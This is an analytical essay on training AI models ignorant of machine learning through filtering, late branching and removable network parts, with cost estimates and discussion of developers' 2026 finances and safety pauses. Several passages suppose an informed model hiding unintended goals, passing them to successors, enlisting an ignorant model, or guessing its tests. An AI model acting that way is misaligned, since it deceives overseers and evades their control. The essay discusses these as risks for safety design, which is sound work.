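Suppose an ordinary pretraining run, including midtraining, costs *C*. The simplest way to get two models is to run it twice, once on filtered text and once on unfiltered text, for 2*C*. The informed model is the one the developer would have built anyway, so it loses no capability. But it isn't trained from the uninformed one, so good test results for one model are weak evidence about the other, and the developer can't follow Millidge's sequence of testing a model and then teaching it.

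A late branch keeps that sequence and costs much less. The developer trains on filtered text for the first 90% of the run and saves a copy of the model. One branch finishes on more filtered text, and the developer tests it. The other starts from the saved copy and finishes on text that includes machine learning. If each branch takes a share *b* of a full run, then

total cost = (1 − *b*)*C* + 2*bC* = (1 + *b*)*C*

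With *b* = 0.1, the total is 0.9*C* + 0.1*C* + 0.1*C* = 1.1*C*, compared with 2*C* for two full runs. If the developer has only *C* available, each model gets half of the usual training with separate runs and about 91% with late branching.

Each branch needs its own post-training, which makes the saving proportionally smaller. If post-training takes another 0.2*C* per model, one ordinary model takes 1.2*C* in total, a late-branched pair takes 1.5*C*, and two separate models take 2.4*C*. Branching off a second model then adds 25% to the total for one model, instead of 10%.

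For some experiments, Tice and colleagues branched several models from one pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so these models differ only in midtraining, the last 9% of the run. Each branch would take roughly 1,800 of a full run's 20,000 chip hours if compute is proportional to the amount of text.

A late branch can cover a whole subject. In the earlier example, 100 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus were about AI. The last tenth of the run is a trillion tokens, so the informed branch could train on all 100 billion and still have 900 billion tokens of other text. However, the AI text would replace 100 billion tokens of other material at the stage when developers use their best text.

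### How well a model learns a subject late

Some of the best evidence comes from a test of how easily an attacker could undo filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For one model, they left out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, then trained it further on a mixture that was half biology. After 350 extra steps, about 4% of the 9,689 in the original run, it could predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model.

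A developer would probably need longer, since a mixture with that much of one subject risks crowding out the others. O'Brien and colleagues' biology-filtered models also hadn't caught up after 300 million tokens, but that was equal to only about 0.05% of their original training text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) directly compared branching with separate full runs. It scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training computation that the ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well, so 1 means no loss. In a small experiment with children's stories, branched models scored 1.03 on the topic they learned late and 0.87 on the other stories. Separate filtered runs scored 0.96 on both. The branched models shared the computing budget of a single run, so part of their loss on the other stories comes from less training.

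Branching did about as well as separate runs in tests with 800-million-parameter models and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Another version needs less compute because it freezes the shared model and trains a small add-on for each subject. It also did about as well as separate runs, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But each subject made up only 0.25% of the text, and Roland and colleagues warn that small add-ons may do worse when there is more to learn.

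The main danger of adding a subject late in training is that the model forgets what it learned earlier. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a subject late damaged older abilities, while mixing it in from the start did not. Their own branches kept training on ordinary text alongside the new subject, which probably helped. Tice and colleagues may have seen some forgetting when they added invented documents about well-behaved AIs. Models trained on these documents throughout scored 0.51 on MMLU, models trained on them only in midtraining or later scored 0.47, and the unfiltered model scored 0.53. The late models' lower scores could be chance, because there was one run of each kind and the late models did slightly better than the unfiltered one at school mathematics.

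Shilov and colleagues also point to two studies suggesting that a model learns a subject less well after pretraining than during it. Nobody seems to have tested late branching with machine learning as the subject, and predicting research papers is much easier than designing a good experiment. A model taught machine learning late might know the terms and standard methods but connect them less with the mathematics and programming it learned earlier. On the present evidence, the informed branch would probably be good at writing training code but somewhat worse than an ordinary model, by an unknown amount, at research that draws on several fields.

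### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A third design trains one network on all the data and confines knowledge of machine learning to a part that the developer can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic method. In ordinary training, every document can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so that documents on a chosen subject change only a chosen region of the network.

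The developer would first label the documents about machine learning and reserve a small part of each layer for them. Training on a labelled document changes only the reserved part. On other documents, the developer switches the reserved part off at least some of the time, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the complete network is the informed model, and removing the reserved part gives the uninformed one.

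Shilov and colleagues did this with biology. With the reserved part removed, their model knew even less biology than a filtered one, and its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. But the complete network was also bad at biology, no better than an ordinary model trained with 85% less. Letting biology text change more of the network raised it to the level of an ordinary model trained with 30% less, but the model with the reserved part removed then knew more biology than a filtered one, though still only as much as an ordinary model trained with 88% less computation.

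Roland and colleagues got a better balance by adding a small module for each subject and letting about half of the subject's training batches also change the shared network. The informed and uninformed versions both came close to separately trained models. A single run produced all five versions they wanted, using a fifth of the compute of five filtered runs.

Their method also works better than filtering when the classifier is poor. When they hid half of the labels, the network without its modules scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lack, while a model trained on equally badly filtered text scored 0.85. They suspect that once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the module too. This could be a large advantage over filtering for a subject as widely scattered as AI.

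Researchers can even add a removable part to a finished model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They added eight experts to every layer of Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and moved its knowledge of dangerous biology into them. Removing the new experts lowered the model's score on a dangerous-biology test from 80.8% to 32.4% (guessing gives 25%) and its MMLU score by 2.9 points.

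However, some of the knowledge came back. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary text with the life sciences removed, the version without the new experts scored 42.8%. Another model, Intern-S2, went from 29.6% to 55.0%. These results are still far better than those of the usual methods of suppressing knowledge after training, but they're a poor basis for assuming that a model will stay ignorant.

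Scores also fell in neighbouring subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU scores. If the removed subject were machine learning, much of the loss would probably be in statistics and scientific computing.

| Design | Pretraining cost | Likely quality of the informed model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full runs | 2*C* | Same as an ordinary model | Tests of one model say little about the other |
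| Branch for the last 10% | 1.1*C* | Close on text prediction, unknown on research | Forgetting, shallow knowledge of the subject |
| Removable part | About 1.05*C* | From poor to nearly ordinary, depending on how strict the separation is | Knowledge leaks into the rest of the network |

The removable part takes the fewest resources but fits Millidge's purpose least well. He wanted a model that doesn't understand its situation while training shapes its goals, and this network is trained on text about machine learning throughout pretraining. Jin and colleagues also post-train the complete network, because their design relies on the new experts to absorb any dangerous knowledge that comes up. A developer could switch the part off before post-training and restore it later, but Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training would affect the separation. The late branch seems the better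 choice for now, because the model learns nothing about machine learning until the developer has tested it.

### The informed model is the one that matters

The strongest argument against keeping two models is that the informed one would do the most sensitive work, so the protection that ignorance provides would be missing where oversight may matter most. Customers would use the uninformed model for tasks like fixing tax forms and summarising meetings. Inside the company, the informed model would write training code, run experiments and perhaps help design the tests for its successor. If it had a goal its developers did not intend, it would know enough to hide the goal and have the access to pass it on.

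The ignorant model would not stay fully ignorant. Both models would probably work on the same company's software, so the ignorant one would read code, comments and messages that the informed one wrote. Filtering the training data gives little protection against explanations in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of confining the knowledge to a removable part of the model. An informed model seeking help could therefore explain the situation to an ignorant one.

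### A smaller group to watch

Defenders of the proposal can answer that a few informed models are easier to oversee than many. Roland and colleagues appeal to least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that each user should have only the permissions the task requires. A company can also record everything its own agents do and cut off their internet access, measures that few customers would accept.

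The benefit depends on how few tasks go to the informed model. Suppose a company's models carry out 100,000 long tasks a day and its staff can check 2,000 of them closely. If every model is informed, staff can check 2% of the tasks that carry the risk. If only 10,000 tasks go to the informed model, they can check 20%. But if AI research accounts for 80,000 of the tasks, they can check only 2.5%. A company with as many research agents as Anthropic could end up sending a large share of its tasks to the informed model unless the uninformed one does as much of the general engineering as it can.

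A third model would answer the objection better, because a narrowly ignorant model can still do most AI research. A developer could train a general model at the middle grade of ignorance, a research model at the narrow grade, and a fully informed model for the few people who work on tests and monitoring. If the three models share the first 90% of pretraining and branch for the last 10%, pretraining them all takes 1.2*C*.

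The research model would still do most of the sensitive work, but it would know much less about how the company might catch it. For this to work, the company would also have to keep its test code away from the research agents, which would be a nuisance for staff who work on both. Even then, a model that understands machine learning well could probably guess some of the tests.

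## Whether ignorance is compatible with frontier investment

Developers spend billions of dollars on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before anyone buys it, and they need customers and investors to cover the cost. A model that knows nothing about machine learning could put off both. Some customers need that knowledge now, and investors are paying for better models, which might arrive later if current models lack that knowledge.

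### What pays for frontier models

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* describes it as the first frontier AI company to do so. Its accounts are therefore public, while many of the figures for OpenAI, which is still private, come from unnamed sources.

The most recent quarterly figures appear in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). An operating loss is the amount by which a company's running costs exceed its revenue.

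| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter | Company statement | Israel National News |
| Anthropic's operating loss | $567 million | Company statement | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI's revenue | About $10 billion, up nearly 50% | Unnamed source | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI's operating loss | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source | PYMNTS |

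The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI may record $80.

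OpenAI's growth has since stalled. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

Programming clearly matters a great deal to Anthropic, but its share of revenue is hard to estimate. Israel National News calls Claude Code a key driver of growth but gives no figure. The share is probably well above the 17% to 35% of conversations in Anthropic's apps that are about programming, because those counts leave out Claude Code, and coding agents process a lot of text. The estimates below assume 60%. OpenAI has a broader business, with about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers and some advertising, although its president, Greg Brockman, has said that business customers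 now bring in most of its revenue.

Both companies need to grow much larger. Anthropic's computing contracts total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Spread evenly over seven years, this would be $91 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, but Anthropic can't meet these commitments for long on its present sales. Anything that slows its growth is therefore a bigger financial problem than losing a small part of today's customers.

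### What investors hear about automated research

According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company must file to sell shares in the United States, is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz is a critic who thinks the filing plays down the dangers, and this is his summary rather than Anthropic's wording. His summary is consistent with how much of its own research Anthropic says Claude already does.

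Anthropic also listed automated research among the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warnings that its models could pass flaws on to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone are weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes a warning more relevant to filtering, in which Anthropic tells investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

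OpenAI has no prospectus yet, but it has publicly said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI could help find improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. However, Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and less to automation.

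The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If METR is right, a developer that gave up this help today would improve its models considerably more slowly.

### A formula for the loss

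A rough account of what ignorance would cost a developer each year has two terms:

yearly loss = (revenue × share of use affected × part of its value lost) + value of slower internal research

Anthropic's limit on frontier development gives an example of the first term. In May 2026, the company stated a run rate of $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03% of traffic. If revenue follows traffic and an affected request loses all its value, then

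$47 billion × 0.0003 × 1 = about $14 million a year

The second term is zero because Anthropic's own staff kept the full model. At its $47 billion run rate, Anthropic takes in $14 million in less than three hours, so on this estimate the limit cost it almost nothing.

This is a poor guide to the middle grade of ignorance. By the earlier comparison, that grade would affect roughly 60 to 120 times as much use, even counting only programming. If all of that use became worthless, the loss would be about $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion.

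Revenue may not be proportional to traffic either. On 30 September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year. If twelve of them, about one in a thousand, each paid $10 million a year and left because of the limit, Anthropic would lose $120 million a year, more than eight times the estimate. A count of flagged requests doesn't include this loss, because a customer who leaves also stops paying for requests that the filter never affected.

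The table applies the first term to Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. For the narrow grade and the two types of filter, the affected share is programming's assumed 60% of revenue multiplied by the earlier estimates of the share of programming requests that would fail. The 15% in the last two rows is a guess at the share of revenue from customers who build products with AI.

| Case | Share of revenue affected | Part of value lost | Yearly loss |
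|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit, without a fallback | 0.03% | 100% | $20 million |
| Narrow grade, at the upper estimate | 0.3% | 100% | $200 million |
| Middle grade, precise filter | 1.4% | 100% | $1.0 billion |
| Middle grade, crude filter | 4.3% | 100% | $2.9 billion |
| Middle grade, customers who build with AI leave | 15% | 100% | $10 billion |
| Middle grade, the same customers stay but do their AI work elsewhere | 15% | 10% | $1.0 billion |

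If 1% of requests outside programming also failed, the loss would rise by only about $0.3 billion. The developer would save some computing on the work it lost, so its profit would fall somewhat less than its revenue.

The result depends most on what customers do when the model can't do what they need. In this example, a better filter saves about $2 billion, but keeping the customers who build with AI saves $9 billion. The developer might keep them by selling an informed model alongside the ignorant one, but that would give up the protection for the users most likely to build AI systems.

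### Why slower research may matter more

The second term is harder to estimate because it depends on future sales. Suppose Anthropic expects its next model to raise its annual revenue rate steadily from $68 billion to $136 billion over the twelve months after release, which is much slower than its recent growth. Suppose also that the research takes seven and a half months with an informed model. The ignorant model in the earlier example made a research project take 40% longer, which would delay the release by three months.

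Revenue would then stay at the old rate for three months before it started to climb. By the end of those three months it would be $17 billion a year below plan, and it would stay that far below for the other nine. The loss over the year would be

½ × $17 billion × 0.25 + $17 billion × 0.75 = about $15 billion

This is five times the loss from a crude filter in the table above. It also recurs. The model after next would take longer too, and the company would fall further behind its original plan with each release.

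Changing two of the assumptions could make the loss much smaller. If half of the seven and a half months is spent waiting for training runs to finish, an ignorant assistant slows only the other half. The delay falls to six weeks and the loss to about $8 billion. If only a third of the expected growth depends on having a better model, and the rest comes from more salespeople and new products, the loss falls further, to less than $3 billion. Pachocki's view that computing and long-term research explain most of OpenAI's recent speed supports a figure towards the lower end, while METR's finding supports a higher one.

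The term would grow if automated research worked as well as the companies hope. In the earlier example, a project that took an automated researcher 10 days still took at least 40 with an ignorant model. A developer that is three months late today could then be more than a year late, and its rivals might have released several models in that time.

A developer could avoid most of the second term by keeping an informed model for its own research, but that model would lack the protection.

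### Which developers could afford it

Most products don't need a model that understands machine learning. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices and entering data, at half the price of two others in its range. A model that knew nothing about machine learning could read an invoice as well, and a customer who buys Terra for this work is unlikely to ask it to fine-tune another model. If halving the price makes commercial sense, a developer could presumably offer a discount of a few percent to make up for occasional failures. Ignorance seems commercially viable for products like this, provided that the developer doesn't train them on the answers of a model that knows machine learning.

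But people who propose filtering worry more about other products, since a model that processes invoices has little opportunity to sabotage AI research. The models with more freedom are the most capable ones, which developers sell to programmers and use for their own research.

For those models, the middle grade looks incompatible with the plans that investors have paid for. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, or 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect the company to grow far larger. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If Anthropic is right that it will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its research, removing knowledge of machine learning from every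 model it trains would mean abandoning the plan.

However, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so they could accept a large loss for the sake of safety even if most other investors objected. Those investors could still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. This is a serious constraint because Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, although the money it has already raised makes it somewhat less dependent on new investment.

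The conflict is also much weaker at the narrow grade. That grade leaves most AI research intact, so neither term of the formula would be large.

### If rivals have to accept it too

Some of the loss at the middle grade comes from competition. A customer who finds one company's model ignorant can switch to another, unless every model has the same gap. Developers might therefore be able to bear the loss if all of them trained ignorant models, but not if only one did.

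Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for $20 billion of new business. They split it equally if their models are equally informed. If only one adopts ignorance, it loses $6 billion of its half to the other. Ignorance also costs each company that adopts it $1 billion in failed requests. Both companies care about safety, and each values the reduction in risk at $3 billion for every developer that adopts ignorance, including itself.

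If only A adopts ignorance, A gets 10 − 6 − 1 + 3 = 6 and B gets 10 + 6 + 3 = 19. If both adopt it, each gets 10 − 1 + 6 = 15. The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year.

| | B stays informed | B adopts ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| A stays informed | A 10, B 10 | A 19, B 6 |
| A adopts ignorance | A 6, B 19 | A 15, B 15 |

A and B are each $4 billion better off staying informed, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay informed and end up with $10 billion each, although they would have $15 billion each if both adopted ignorance. A promise to adopt ignorance doesn't solve this, because each company would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than $4 billion for training an informed model would solve it, because adopting ignorance would then be the better choice for both.

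The problem disappears if the filter drives away few enough customers. Suppose a narrow filter drives away only $1 billion of business and costs $0.2 billion in failed requests, and each company values the safety at half as much, $1.5 billion. In billions, a company that adopts it alone gets 10 − 1 − 0.2 + 1.5 = 10.3, compared with 10 without the filter. It would therefore adopt the filter without waiting for anyone else.

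A safety measure can also help a company recruit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei describing how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Amodei says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that staying at the frontier to set an example also encourages the other companies to race. In the two-company example, filtering would have to bring in more than $4 billion of business or talent to cover its cost, which seems a lot to expect from a measure most customers would never notice.

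Real agreements would also have to include more than two companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long. On this view, China would catch up before an agreement between American companies had made the risk very small, unless China joined it. Filtering at the middle grade has the same problem, since a Chinese developer with informed models would catch up faster. The problem is smaller for the narrow grade, which hardly slows developers down.

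An agreement would also have to cover the models that companies use internally, or the race to automate research would go on as before.

### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers have accepted some delays for safety, which suggests how large a loss they might tolerate. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests. The cancelled release may be one reason OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, though its price cuts may also have contributed. That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Its leaders have since acknowledged that the pause hurt the company competitively,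 according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Amodei argued for a more general slowdown that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, governments to regulate the pace with industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. But Mowshowitz concludes from its S-1 that it won't slow down alone, because it thinks the other measures have to apply to the whole industry.

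OpenAI's leaders also want shared limits. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they can monitor their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman supported the proposal, and he and Brockman later argued that common standards would keep careful developers from being disadvantaged.

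One way to measure the limit would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If this is the natural logarithm, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which ones.

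A limit like this would favor an ML-ignorant model. An AI company's internal code is full of machine learning, so a filtered model would predict it worse than an informed model with the same general ability. The filtered model's developer could then keep improving it in other subjects for longer before it reached the limit. This would reward filtering, but it would also make the measure misleading, because a filtered model could be more capable in other subjects than its score suggested. As Exame points out, perplexity measured after pretraining also does not reflect what a model gains in later training.

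On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment from teams that make models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

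Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Research on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. He accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, since a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

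Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Nobody outside the company saw the planned start date for pretraining or will see the actual one, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a large loss. As the post says, it doesn't prove that they welcomed the delay, because a group of share indexes was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track them had to buy.

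By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic up to $8 billion in revenue over a year, so its willingness to accept one is some evidence that it could afford the middle grade of ignorance. But Anthropic chose this delay once and can end it at any time, whereas the middle grade would also delay every later model, and reversing it would take new training. OpenAI's pause and Mythos's months in reserve were temporary too, and all of these delays left the models' knowledge intact.

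A law requiring companies to wait before using a new model for capability research would reduce the disadvantage of training an ignorant one, because competitors couldn't use their best models for that research during the wait either. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research half the time, compared with 8% for Anthropic's 14-day wait. It is uncertain whether such a law will pass. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and may push for new safety rules, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development.
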